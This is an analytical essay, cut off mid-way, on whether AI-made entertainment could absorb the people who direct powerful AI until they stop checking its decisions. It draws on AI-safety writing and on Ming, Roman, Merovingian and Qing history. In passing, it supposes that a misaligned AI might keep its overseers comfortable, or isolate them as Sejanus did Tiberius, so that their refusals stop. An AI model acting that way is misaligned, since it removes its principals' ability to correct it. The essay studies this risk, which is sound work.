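# Would people who direct powerful AI stop overseeing it once absorbed in AI-made pleasure and comfort?

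## The worry and the argument behind it

AI systems make a growing share of decisions for companies, governments and individuals. The usual safeguard against a bad decision is a person who can examine it and reject it. Much of the writing on AI safety is about how this safeguard could fail because an AI deceives the person or acts too fast for them to check. It could also fail because the person loses interest. A system able to run a firm or a ministry could provide entertainment, company and comfort to whoever is in charge of it, and checking its decisions would have to compete with these for that person's attention.

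Suppose a woman owns a company that runs a country's ports and power stations through one AI system. The system needs her approval for anything large, and it sends her about forty proposals a day, each with a summary, a forecast and a button. It also writes a serial drama for her alone. The characters remember what she told them last week, the plot turns on things she has always wanted to happen, and each episode lasts until she tires of it. Between episodes she clears the forty proposals in two minutes, then returns to the drama. The system has given her no false information. She could still refuse any or all of the proposals, and some years ago she often did.

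### The terms

She is a *principal*, meaning a person or body that an AI system acts for and that has the authority to direct or stop it. Her serial is a *superstimulus*, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything the response evolved for. LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a superstimulus as something that satisfies a desire better than anything our ancestors encountered, at the expense of survival, reproduction or some other large goal. The first definition, which doesn't include harm, is more useful here because nobody yet knows whether a delightful serial impairs its viewer's judgment.

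*Capture* is a state in which pleasure or comfort takes so much of a principal's attention that decisions no longer get independent judgment. (Economists use the word for an industry that wins over its regulator. Nobody has bought the port owner.)

The port owner has stopped providing *meaningful oversight*, which is oversight by someone who understands a decision well enough to reject it, has the power to do so, and would do so if it were bad. The phrase is familiar from European data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A firm could try to escape the restriction by having an employee press a key to approve each decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes the EU guidelines against this, which say that oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture"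 and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary of the same guidelines, uses the term *rubber-stamping* for approving decisions without examining them. The AEPD note also calculates that someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day has to get through 21 pages a minute. The port owner spends three seconds on each proposal, but she chooses that pace herself, whereas an employer sets the reviewer's.

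In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer needs four things to be effective, and that these four are enough. The first is causal power, which means the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and the remedies. The third is self-control, which means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same list.

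The port owner still has causal power. She has lost epistemic access because she reads nothing, but it is hard to say why she doesn't read. Sterz and colleagues' examples of lost self-control include sleep deprivation, intoxication, and work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, such as monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the serial affects her like a drug, she has lost self-control too. If she could switch it off but prefers not to, she still has self-control, but her intentions no longer fit her role. The difference matters for blame, since on their account a person without self-control is not morally responsible. It also affects which remedies could work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that more motivating and satisfying oversight work could make the right intentions more likely. That might bring an owner who has come to prefer her serial back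 to her role, but it would do little for one who cannot switch it off.

*Delegation*, which is part of ordinary management, means handing over decisions while still checking the results and being able to take the decisions back. The worry is about *abdication*, which means handing over decisions and no longer checking them, whether or not one keeps formal authority. The port owner has abdicated, although every order still carries her approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar distinction, arguing that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The word "effective" matters because people can keep formal decision rights, as the port owner does, after they have stopped checking the decisions.

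### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, published *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (now on LessWrong) in March 2007. He started from reports that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, and asked how a product could keep people using it despite hunger and exhaustion. He used the candy bar as his model. It has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food a hunter-gatherer ever tasted, so it appeals to human taste buds more than the foods they evolved to detect. Taste used to be a fair guide to nourishment, but manufacturers can now make food tastier while leaving the nourishment out. Because people can't taste healthfulness, the market pressure to make food healthy is weaker than the pressure to make it tasty.

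In the rest of the essay, Yudkowsky makes an economic argument. Game makers compete, so a firm that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers (the figures are illustrative), and the incentive continues well past the point where players come to harm. People can refuse, but refusing takes effort, and human willpower evolved when temptations were milder. Yudkowsky treats willpower as a supply that runs down with use, but gives no measurement of it.

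Some of the essay's first readers replied that people manage temptation by avoiding it. One had never bought *World of Warcraft* because they expected to become addicted. Another pointed out that people who know they have a weakness for candy can choose a workplace without a candy machine, and that economists' models usually find such arrangements good enough, unless people underestimate their weakness. Similarly, a principal who expects capture could fix her working hours or appoint a deputy with a veto, but she would have to want to do so and act before she is captured.

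The temptations Yudkowsky describes come from firms selling the same product to millions. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, considered what an AI might do to the people it serves. Dai's two main posts are *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, dated 13 and 16 December 2018 on LessWrong's index page *Human-AI Safety*. Both are about what Dai calls human safety problems. *Human safety problem*, an entry in Issawiki, a wiki on AI safety, defines one as the human counterpart of a safety problem in AI. For example, a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory may behave dangerously in an office because the office differs from the conditions it was trained in, which engineers call distributional shift. A person may likewise go wrong in a situation unlike any they have learned to deal with.

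Dai argues that human values, like the judgments of a trained system, work in the range of conditions that formed them, and that there is no reason to expect them to work far outside it. A powerful AI can take people outside that range very fast by giving them new powers, situations and options. Some of these may be irresistible to parts of human motivation, such as stronger versions of video-game and social-media addiction. None of this requires bad intent or bad engineering. An AI that sincerely tries to work out what a person likes most is in effect searching for what engineers call adversarial examples, inputs that cause a trained system to make mistakes. Such a search could have produced the port owner's serial, even if the system was trying to please her throughout.

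In the discussion under the posts, one researcher doubted the analogy because people have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and should be able to use it to notice when their intuition is wrong. Dai granted that the two check each other and that the confusion people feel when they disagree is a real safeguard. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want, and Dai doubted that the safeguard would hold against an optimiser much stronger than another human. Capture adds a simpler problem, because something has to prompt people to reason, and pleasure and comfort seldom do. Another commenter made a similar point, writing that if everybody took recreational drugs without side effects all the time, it seems unlikely that anyone would check whether this was what people had wanted.

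Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes the item, now worded as power that AI grants over, for example, "vast virtual environments". Such power might corrupt human values, or it might reveal "a dismaying true nature". The second possibility complicates the worry about capture. Perhaps the port owner never cared about ports and kept reading only because she had to. If so, her serial has not corrupted her values, and it is less obvious that she should be held to the choices a more attentive version of her would make.

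*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without human participation. Once machines do the work better, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who do not. Machines take over artistic creation and companionship as well as labour and decision-making, so people would get their stories and friends from the same source that governs them. This argument depends on competition, so it does not apply to an owner of powerful AI who has no rivals. She could keep reviewing the AI's proposals indefinitely, but she might still stop if she became absorbed in the pleasure and comfort it provided.

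*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for gradual disempowerment depends on present institutions being aligned well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they are not, the rest of the argument needs to be reexamined. The worry about capture similarly assumes that principals were overseeing their AI before they became absorbed in pleasure and comfort.

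### The argument in five steps

Neither Yudkowsky nor Dai set out a full argument from pleasure to lost control. Put together, their points need five steps:

1. AI supplies pleasures that are stronger, and better fitted to the person, than any before.
2. Those pleasures keep their hold over time.
3. They crowd out the work of deciding.
4. The principal approves the remaining decisions unread.
5. Nobody else corrects the result, and it departs from what an attentive principal would have chosen.

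Sienicki and Sienicki caution that, in arguments for AI catastrophe generally, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If each of the five steps here had a four in five chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. But principals can also approve decisions unread for reasons unrelated to pleasure, so a reader who rejects the first three steps still has reason to worry about the last two.

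The supply of pleasures is the easiest part of the argument to document. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) collects figures on use. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025, 73 per cent had used AI companions and just over half were regular users. The most common reason they gave was entertainment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a third of 2,028 British residents had used AI in the past year for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a similar purpose. Kommers and Holtzman expect much more AI entertainment, because they think AI companies will need the revenue to fund their computing infrastructure. These figures are evidence of wide use, but not of pleasures as strong as the argument requires, and teenagers using chatbots are in a very different position from people who run institutions. AI entertainment is also less consistently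 tailored to the individual than the example of the port owner's serial suggests. *Dream machine* (2026) points out that the personalised music services available in 2025–26, including Spotify's AI DJ, choose existing works for each listener rather than making new ones.

Kommers and Holtzman cite a five-week study of people's AI use that bears on whether AI entertainment keeps its hold. Participants' motivation to use AI for practical purposes rose by about 20 per cent and levelled off after the first week. Their motivation to use it for entertainment rose for longer, levelling off at an increase of around 30 per cent. Five weeks of self-reported motivation cannot settle much about whether the hold lasts. The usual objection is that it would weaken through *hedonic adaptation*, the fading of pleasure or pain as a person gets used to a changed situation. Against this, others argue that a system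 that monitors its audience can change what it offers before people get used to it.

*Dream machine* has the best evidence against crowding out. In the audience data its author has seen, the time people spend on media each day has not grown meaningfully in a decade, despite the industry's efforts to make its products more absorbing. A film made separately for each viewer would therefore replace other entertainment rather than add to the total. If that is right, the port owner gives up television for her serial and reads her proposals as before. But these are averages over whole populations, and most people have an employer who notices when they stop working. Media time may stay flat because people's appetite for it runs out, in which case principals are as safe as anyone. But if it stays flat because people have to work, a principal who answers to nobody lacks that protection.

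An owner who is short of time can still oversee the system by delegating. She can raise the threshold above which proposals reach her and read those few with care, check a random sample, or hire someone to object. Rubber-stamping comes about when she has less time but just as many proposals to review. People are tempted to let this happen when the system has a good record. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long spell without bad consequences breeds what psychologists have called "learned carelessness". A better system therefore gives its owner better reasons to stop reading proposals, whether or not she is absorbed in the serial.

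The last step holds only if the system makes an error and nobody else catches it. A deputy, a court, an auditor or a rival may catch it. Or the system may propose just what the owner would have approved after careful reading, in which case her inattention does no harm that day. The danger is clearest with a *misaligned AI*, one whose goals differ from those its principals want it to have, because her refusals were what kept it from acting on its own goals. Even a well-aligned system may drift, because it also learned what she wanted from her refusals and no longer gets any. Material comfort is not evidence that the outcome is acceptable. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of influence over civilisation's course, and allow that it could come with survival and prosperity.

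### What capture is not

Several other failures also end with someone approving something that was never properly checked. In *deception*, the principal pays attention but the information is false. For example, a minister might spend an hour studying a report of a dam inspection that never took place, then approve the dam's reopening.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. For example, a bank's credit officer might approve a loan because the software recommended it and has been right all year, even when nothing more enjoyable is distracting the officer from checking. Researchers have run many experiments on this bias with people who review AI output.

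With *lost skill*, the principal wants to check the system's work but can no longer do so. For example, a finance minister who has left the budget to the system for ten years opens it and cannot follow it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo argues that human inefficiency leads to deeper delegation, which erodes human capacity and makes resistance increasingly difficult.

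*Deliberate delegation* may not be a failure. For example, a shipping firm's owner lets an AI system schedule all maintenance, but audits a sample every month and has twice taken the job back. The equivalent for a whole society is a *handover*, in which people deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to AI. Some people openly defended this idea in 2026.

We can roughly tell these conditions apart by asking what would restore the person's judgment. Taking the serial away might work for the port owner. It would not help the minister with the false report, who needs a true one, or the minister who has forgotten how to read a budget. But one condition can make another more likely. Ten years of capture would leave anyone out of practice, and an AI that wanted to deceive its overseers would find it easier if they were enjoying themselves.

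### Three kinds of principal

If a *single ruler or owner* directs the AI, absorbing that one person in pleasure and comfort is enough to end oversight, and the AI has only one set of tastes to learn. But that person bears the full consequences of every decision, so nobody has a stronger reason to pay attention.

A small committee looks safer than a single owner, but how much safer depends on its voting rule. Suppose each of five members independently has a one in two chance of becoming too absorbed to pay attention. If any one member can block a proposal, oversight fails only when all five stop paying attention, a chance of one in 32. If rejecting a proposal takes a majority, oversight fails once three have stopped, and the chance of that is one in two, the same as with a single owner. Assuming independence is also generous, because the same system would probably be entertaining all five,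 and a member who sees four contented colleagues approve everything has less reason to examine a proposal.

AI-made pleasure could weaken a public's oversight without absorbing people very strongly. Each voter already has grounds for *rational apathy*, which means ignoring a decision because one's own stake in it is too small to justify the effort of following it. Each improvement in the other ways to spend time makes that effort a little harder to justify. But the public has always relied on journalists, opposition parties, courts and a few obsessives to read proposals on its behalf. An entertained public may therefore keep adequate oversight as long as those people keep working and everyone else listens when they raise concerns.

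No case so far contains all five steps. Each case below tests some of them, usually for one kind of principal. Shareholders are a useful comparison because few people find owning shares entertaining. If shareholders still approve things without reading them, pleasure isn't needed to explain it.

| Case | Kind of principal | Steps it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers who withdrew while ministers and eunuchs governed | Single ruler | 3, 4 and 5: whether pleasure drew them from work, who read the papers, who corrected mistakes |
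| Ibn Khaldun's theory of luxury and declining dynasties | Ruling family, over generations | 2 and 3: whether comfort keeps its hold and wears down the capacity to rule |
| Rich and powerful people who keep working | Single owner | 3, mostly as evidence against it |
| Research on whether pleasure fades | Any | 2, and through it 1 |
| Shareholders who own companies without directing them | Many small owners, with a board as committee | 4 and 5, with pleasure absent |
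| Voters with abundant entertainment | Public | 3, 4 and 5 |
| People who review AI output today | Employees acting for a principal | 4 |
| A misaligned AI that keeps its overseers comfortable | Any | 1 and 5: pleasures with a purpose behind them, and errors that favour the AI |
| The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI | Public | 5: whether a departure from human choices would be a loss |

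## Rulers who withdrew while ministers and eunuchs governed

Hereditary rulers are the closest historical parallel to the port owner. Nobody could dismiss them, their approval turned proposals into orders, and the people who brought them their papers often arranged their amusements too. Within fifty years, two emperors of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644), Wanli and his grandson Tianqi, neglected their decision-making. Pleasure explains much of Tianqi's neglect but little of Wanli's.

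Ming government depended on the emperor reading memorials, the reports, requests and complaints that officials sent him. A few senior officials, the grand secretaries, drafted replies, and the emperor or someone writing for him wrote the final version in red ink. The dynasty's founder had abolished the post of chancellor, so no minister had the authority to decide for the emperor. Macmillan's *Problems with the Imperial Institution*, an excerpt from a history textbook, explains that emperors turned to secretaries and eunuchs to manage the paperwork. The eunuchs were castrated palace servants whose position was close to slavery, but they saw the emperor every day, which hardly any official did.

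### Wanli stops answering

Wanli came to the throne as a child in 1572. EBSCO's biography describes him as an intelligent young ruler who held regular audiences and cared about the frontier and the welfare of his people. In the late 1580s he cancelled the early-morning audiences, and after 1591 he stopped attending public sacrifices. *Blood and History in China* (Dardess, 2002), a history of the court struggles of the 1620s, reports that when he suddenly called the officials to a palace hall in June 1615, he had not seen or spoken with anyone in the outer bureaucracy since 1602.

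He also stopped filling jobs. By 1604 nearly half the prefectural offices were vacant, along with more than half the posts of minister and vice-minister in the two capitals, Beijing and Nanjing. Some officials who got no answer to their resignations went home. This was illegal, but nobody punished them.

Much of the bad feeling came from a dispute over the succession. The dynasty's house law gave the throne to the eldest son, but officials suspected Wanli of preferring a younger son by his favourite concubine, Lady Zheng. For fifteen years he made excuses for not naming an heir, while officials protested and speculated. He gave in to pressure and named the eldest in October 1601, but he kept the younger son in Beijing until he gave in again in 1614. The following year a man with a stick got into the heir's palace and knocked down an elderly eunuch. Many officials suspected that Lady Zheng's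 family had sent him to kill the heir. The incident brought Wanli out in June 1615. He held his grown heir's hand in front of the court and scolded the officials for trying to come between them.

Traditional Chinese historians blamed Wanli's withdrawal on drink, sex, greed and laziness. Samurai Archives, a history wiki, summarises a different reading, associated with the historian Ray Huang, in which Wanli went on "strike" against officials who restricted his freedom and power. He refused to answer memorials, authorise appointments or accept resignations. Silence was one of the few ways he could act against his officials that they could not overrule by citing precedent.

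The best evidence that he was on strike is how selective he was about which business he handled. When soldiers mutinied in the frontier city of Ningxia in 1592, he called in his minister of war at once, later had a hesitant commander arrested, and approved a plan to flood the city. In the late 1590s he sent eunuchs into the provinces to collect mining taxes. He answered their reports promptly, often on the day they arrived, and ignored the officials who complained about the eunuchs. A man absorbed in pleasure would be unlikely to choose so carefully what to answer. Dardess likewise describes someone who hated pressure and habitually left contentious memorials unanswered.

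Illness may explain some of the rest. Wanli complained of dizziness from 1589, and in 1615 he told the officials that he had no strength in his legs. Archaeologists who opened his tomb in the 1950s reported morphine in his bones, which suggests that he used opium regularly. His opium use looks more like capture by pleasure than anything else in his story, but he may have taken the drug to relieve his symptoms, and no one can tell how many memorials he left unanswered because of it.

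The hostile accounts came from Confucian scholar-officials, who wrote most of the history and had a grievance against Wanli. He had ignored them, protected army officers against them and given their tax-collecting work to eunuchs. The next dynasty, the Qing, sponsored the official *History of Ming*, finished in 1739, and had an interest in showing that the Ming deserved to fall. In 1620, within months of Wanli's death, one official wrote that the old emperor had grown "lazy and remiss", but he was arguing that Wanli's grandson should not choose his own grand secretaries as Wanli had done. Modern historians agree that Wanli cancelled audiences, left posts vacant and did not answer papers. They disagree about why he withdrew and how much harm it did, since deputies ran many of the empty offices and the state went on collecting taxes, relieving famines and putting down revolts.

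No servant ruled in Wanli's place. Eunuchs handled most of the hundreds of papers that arrived each day, but they usually confirmed what the grand secretaries had proposed. He also left the top eunuch post empty for long periods, which made it harder for eunuchs and officials to act together. The effect of inattention depends a great deal on what happens to a proposal when nobody answers it. Wanli often left proposals unanswered, so his neglect led to stalled decisions and empty offices. The port owner approves what she hasn't read, so her neglect would lead to bad orders being carried out promptly.

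### Tianqi and Wei Zhongxian

Wanli's eldest son outlived him by little more than a month, so Wanli's grandson Tianqi became emperor in October 1620 at fourteen. A eunuch tutor had taught him parts of one classic, and he now began formal lessons with court officials. Dardess thinks he had some kind of learning disability. He could follow the main idea of a text but disliked sitting still, and two years into his reign he was still working through an illustrated children's book about good and bad rulers.

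Tianqi's ministers tried to adapt the work to his abilities. Under a plan of November 1620, he would have a lesson, then rest in a private room where a senior eunuch would give him the day's most important memorials. The grand secretaries would wait next door to explain anything he didn't understand. Another official suggested that his tutors underline the parts that mattered. The plan was sensible for a weak reader, and in time it might have given him something like meaningful oversight. It worked for about a week, but the classroom was draughty and Tianqi suspended the lessons until February. He later attended with some regularity until his final illness, but he never came to handle the paperwork himself.

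He wanted the company of his wet nurse, Madame Ke, and Wei Zhongxian, an illiterate eunuch in his fifties who had once served meals to the infant Tianqi and his mother. Wei was good at finding fruit out of season. Once Tianqi was emperor, Wei's job grew to include organising his entertainment. Wei filled the palace with flowers, put on plays and had trees cleared so that the emperor could watch horse races. Several hundred eunuchs worked on the imperial meals. Another eunuch had organised a palace army of about 3,000, which performed swordsmanship and drum dances and fired cannon. In 1621 a gun blew up in front of Tianqi and took off the hand of the eunuch who fired it.

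Tianqi is now best known for carpentry. The *History of Ming* describes him working with axe, saw and lacquer for years without tiring. It says Wei and his associates brought him state business just as he was measuring and cutting, and that he, annoyed at the interruption, told them he understood and they should see to it. If this happened, Wei got approval without review by choosing when to ask.

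The story suited its compilers because it put much of the blame for a dynasty's collapse on a frivolous emperor and a cunning eunuch. But the emperor's amusements had been linked to Wei's control of paperwork long before 1739. In December 1621 Liu Zongzhou, a philosopher and official, complained to the throne that Wei was distracting the emperor with plays and military parades and had taken over the drafting of imperial replies. Liu was an enemy of Wei's, so his complaint doesn't settle the matter either, but it does show that people in Beijing were making the charge in the first years of the reign, while they could still see some of what went on.

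Dardess describes a more active emperor than the one at the workbench. He kept Madame Ke in the palace through months of insulting protest and took personal control over the choice of grand secretaries. In March 1625 he told the grand secretaries in person that he had identified a clique among the officials and was punishing it. He was an orphan who held on to anyone he believed cared for him, and affection may have kept him loyal to Madame Ke and Wei more than any of the shows did.

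He meant the Donglin, a faction of officials who wanted to keep the morally unfit out of high office and claimed a right to interfere in palace affairs. In July 1624 one of them, Yang Lian, accused Wei of twenty-four crimes, including murder and usurping the grand secretaries' powers. About seventy officials wrote in Yang's support. Within weeks another critic, Wan Jing, died after being flogged a hundred strokes. In 1625 the palace ordered Yang and five others arrested on bribery charges, based on a confession that the prison director may have written himself. Dardess counts twelve leading Donglin men whom the regime killed in custody, and a thirteenth who killed himself before he could be arrested. The regime also closed academies and published a book on the old court disputes, which served as a list of hundreds of officials to promote or remove.

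Wei needed officials as well as eunuchs to do this. Officials who hated the Donglin supplied names and drafted orders, and some of them had been friendly to the faction until it attacked them. The quarrel would probably have been bitter without Wei, since the Donglin treated compromise as corruption, but his control of the palace let the Donglin's enemies use the emperor's prisons.

Tianqi died on 30 September 1627, aged twenty-one. His younger brother, the Chongzhen emperor, banished Wei from the capital, and Wei killed himself on the road in December. Madame Ke died the same month. Wei had controlled the secret police, and high officials had called him master, but his power depended on Tianqi's favour alone, and he died about ten weeks after the emperor did.

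### Access, paperwork and seals

Wanli's reign shows that a ruler can withdraw without a servant becoming powerful. To gain power under Tianqi, Wei also needed to control who could speak to the emperor, what happened to the papers, and which orders went out in the emperor's name.

Madame Ke could decide which eunuchs got near the emperor, and she favoured Wei. Officials then had to work through him. Ye Xianggao, the chief grand secretary, did so by choice. He told Wei that a minister who argued with the emperor in person would come into open conflict with him, whereas a eunuch who saw the emperor daily could plead and cajole until he changed his mind. This worked fairly well for about two years, and Ye often got orders changed. But the most experienced statesman in the government was now reaching the emperor through a man he might one day need to accuse.

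Because Wei controlled access to the emperor, he could also tell him what was in documents the emperor was not going to read. In 1622 a newly appointed official named Wen Zhenmeng criticised the lifelessness of court ceremonies, at which officials trooped up and down "like puppets on stage". According to Wen's later account, which probably came from a source in the palace, Wei waited for a puppet show and then told Tianqi that Wen had called the emperor himself a puppet. An order soon came for Wen to receive eighty strokes. Other officials got the punishment reduced to a demotion, but they did not dare raise the matter with Tianqi directly after Wei threatened to have them arrested.

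Eunuchs controlled the paperwork from the beginning of Tianqi's reign, when the drafting of replies moved from the grand secretaries' office into the inner palace. Officials complained that orders no grand secretary had seen were appearing in the middle of the night, and asked how anyone could know who had written them and applied the imperial seal. The palace replied that the emperor was doing business in his own apartment with effective help from his eunuchs, but this reply came by the same route as the orders in question. Dardess often writes that "the Palace" decided something, because it is impossible to say whether the emperor did.

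The seal mattered because people obeyed orders that carried it. The Donglin leaders believed so firmly in the emperor's authority that they surrendered to his police even in towns where crowds were ready to riot for them. They knew, or strongly suspected, that Wei was behind the orders, but they still treated them as the emperor's. Wei could therefore rule without persuading the country that he should, as long as he controlled the issuing of the emperor's orders.

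Yang Lian planned to read his accusations aloud to Tianqi at a court ceremony on 14 July 1624, where no eunuch could intercept them. The palace apparently heard of the plan and cancelled the ceremony, so Yang submitted them in writing. According to a story that reached him from inside the palace, Tianqi received the memorial at lunch while Wei knelt beside it and spoke of how faithfully he had served the emperor's dead mother. Tianqi told Wei to get up, and sent the memorial to the grand secretaries for a draft reply. The grand secretary who wrote the draft had been indirectly mocked in the memorial as Wei's protégé. When the ceremony finally took place on 20 July, armed guards surrounded the emperor and the ushers had orders to let nobody speak.

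An attentive emperor might not have sided with Yang. A friend had warned Yang to take out the gossip about palace women, because if the emperor could not confirm it, he would reject the well-founded charges too. Yang left it in, and the palace's reply concentrated on it. Still, an attentive emperor could have questioned both men. That December, Sun Chengzong, a frontier commander who had once been Tianqi's favourite tutor, travelled some two hundred miles to talk to him in person, but got only as far as the outskirts of Beijing. Wei went weeping to the emperor's bedside, officials mobilised troops against a coup that Sun was not attempting, and an edict sent Sun back to the frontier.

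### Tiberius on Capri

The Roman historian Tacitus describes a servant who went further than Wei and encouraged his ruler to leave. Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the emperor Tiberius. In Tacitus's account, he urged Tiberius to live somewhere pleasant away from Rome. Sejanus expected to control who saw the emperor and, because soldiers carried the emperor's letters, most of those too. He also expected the ageing Tiberius to hand over more and more of the work once he had grown used to seclusion. A misaligned AI might follow the same plan with its overseer.

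Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and soon settled on the island of Capri. He never returned to the city, and Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, became the most powerful man in it. But in 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to someone else and sent the Senate a long letter denouncing Sejanus, who sat listening as it was read. Sejanus was dead by the end of the day. Tiberius could not have done this if Sejanus had cut him off completely. One ancient account says Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia warned him, which would mean at least one person could still get word to him without Sejanus stopping it.

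Tacitus repeats the common view that Sejanus got Tiberius to leave Rome, but doubts it because Tiberius stayed away for another six years after Sejanus's death. He wonders whether the emperor wanted somewhere private for his cruelty and lust. Tacitus was a senator who had lived under a later emperor he regarded as a tyrant, and he wrote some eighty years after Tiberius's death. Nobody could have known what Sejanus had been thinking. Modern historians accept the move to Capri, the rise of Sejanus and his sudden fall. Many of them discount the tales of debauchery, which Romans told about most emperors they hated, and stress that Tiberius went on governing by letter. He governed poorly this way, and senators had to guess what he wanted, but he kept the power to decide and sometimes used it.

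### The last Merovingian kings

The Merovingians ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, until 751. French tradition calls the later ones *rois fainéants*, or do-nothing kings. The phrase goes back to Einhard, a courtier and biographer of Charlemagne, who described the last Merovingian as a king in name, with long hair and a flowing beard. He sat on the throne, received ambassadors and gave them answers that others had suggested to him or even forced on him. The kingdom was ruled by the mayor of the palace, whose office had originally been to manage the royal household.

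Einhard was born about 25 years after the last of these kings lost his throne to the mayor Pepin, the father of Einhard's patron, Charlemagne. Einhard needed the Merovingians to look ridiculous, because if they had been capable rulers, Charlemagne came from a family of usurpers.

Historians accept that power passed to the mayors over the century after King Dagobert's death in 639, but they no longer think the kings' idleness caused it. Several kings came to the throne as children, and the mayors had land, armed followers and victories in war. Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century historian, thought it was common for ministers to seclude young rulers. Around 700, some kings still heard lawsuits and sometimes decided them against the mayor's own family. A king in 750 may have been idle because he had no power left to use. Any pleasures he enjoyed came after the loss of power, so they are weak evidence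 of what caused it.

The mayors nevertheless found it hard to manage without a king. Charles Martel, Pepin's father, ruled without one after 737, but his sons put Childeric III on the throne in 743, apparently because their own authority was in dispute. They still wanted documents to carry a king's name. A household officer called the referendary reported on royal letters before they were signed and sealed, and whoever directed such officers could issue orders in the king's name. Pepin deposed Childeric in 751, when he no longer needed to act through a king. Wei never reached the point where he could govern without an emperor, and he lost his position when Tianqi died.

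### Rulers who kept reading

Louis XIV of France lived in as much luxury as any ruler in Europe, but he worked at governing almost every day. When his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, died in 1661, Louis announced that he would not replace him. He kept to this for the remaining fifty-four years of his reign, sitting in council with his ministers and hearing their reports himself. His daily timetable included the hunts, plays and fountains of Versailles alongside these meetings. His reign suggests that comfort does not reliably stop a ruler from governing.

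Louis also used pleasure on other people. In the usual account, he drew the great nobles to Versailles, where they competed for rooms, pensions and small honours such as attending him as he dressed, which left them less time and independence to rebel. Historians have since narrowed this account, because most French nobles never lived at Versailles and many cooperated with the crown because they profited from it. Where the account does hold, the king arranged the entertainment, and the nobles who lost their independence were the people who might have checked him.

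Dardess notes that the Qing emperors, Manchus from the north-east who ruled China after the Ming, worked to prevent the return of both weak emperors and all-out factional war. Many people under the Qing blamed the Ming collapse on the moral extremism of the Donglin, not only on eunuchs. Still, three of the Qing emperors' arrangements look like responses to Tianqi's reign.

The Qing rulers restricted the eunuchs. An early Qing emperor put up an iron tablet in the palace that threatened death for any eunuch who meddled in government, and a household department run by the emperor's own Manchu and Chinese bondservants took over much of the eunuchs' work. The Qing also educated their princes rigorously. The sons of the Kangxi emperor (reigned 1661–1722) began lessons before dawn and studied the Chinese classics, Manchu, riding and archery. A prince with that schooling might still turn out badly,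 and Kangxi twice deposed his chosen heir, but the prince would at least be able to read the reports that officials sent to the throne.

Secret memorials dealt most directly with the problem of access. Under Kangxi, selected officials began writing to the emperor privately, outside the ordinary channels, and Kangxi's son Yongzheng (reigned 1722–1735) greatly extended the practice. An official sent his report in a locked box, and the emperor read it, wrote comments on it in red and sent it back. No secretary or eunuch stood between them to summarise, delay or redraft the report. Several officials in a province might write without knowing what the others had said, so the emperor could also compare their reports.

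But the system relied on an emperor like Yongzheng, who wrote replies late into the night. Tianqi disliked reading reports, and the boxes would have given him more to read. Someone would have offered to help him, and because the reports were secret, no other official would have known what they contained. The ban on political eunuchs also didn't stop other favourites from gaining power. Heshen, a former palace guard, grew enormously powerful and rich in the old age of Yongzheng's son, the Qianlong emperor. Qianlong's successor arrested Heshen within days of Qianlong's death.

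### Which steps the cases support

The third of the five steps is that pleasure crowds out deciding, and these rulers support it less than their reputations suggest. Tianqi is the one good case, but he was a boy who found reading difficult, and he might well have neglected his memorials even without puppets or horses. Wanli seems to have withdrawn because he disliked his officials, the Merovingians lost power to stronger families, and Louis had every pleasure available and kept going to his meetings. Chroniclers also tend to remember idle rulers whose servants did something terrible more than those who enjoyed themselves while honest ministers did the work, so the surviving cases probably exaggerate the danger.

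The fourth step, approving decisions unread, has much better support. Under Tianqi, orders went out for years with the emperor's authority but without his examination, and intelligent people close to the throne could not tell which ones he had considered. He often did not have to approve anything himself, so this was closer to abdication than to rubber-stamping. Plays, horse races and an affectionate nurse were enough to distract a young man who did not want to do the reading, so the argument may hold with weaker pleasures than its first step assumes. None of the cases shows whether a much stronger pleasure would have distracted a ruler like Louis or Yongzheng from governing.

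As for the last step, people did notice that something had gone wrong, and seventy officials wrote to say so in 1624. They failed because only the emperor could act on their complaint, and it had to reach him through the people they were accusing. Tiberius corrected his own mistake while he still had an independent source of information and soldiers who would obey him. In China, the correction came when the emperor died and his brother, who owed Wei nothing, took over. If a principal lives for a very long time, or leaves the same AI system to an heir, there might be no such chance to correct the mistake.

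## Ibn Khaldun on luxury and the decline of ruling families

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406), a judge and politician who served at several courts in North Africa and Spain, argued that ruling families decline in a regular order, not just through bad luck. He thought this happened largely because the people who win power grow up without comfort, while their descendants grow up with it. If he was right, comfort will be a greater danger to the port owner's grandson than it is to her.

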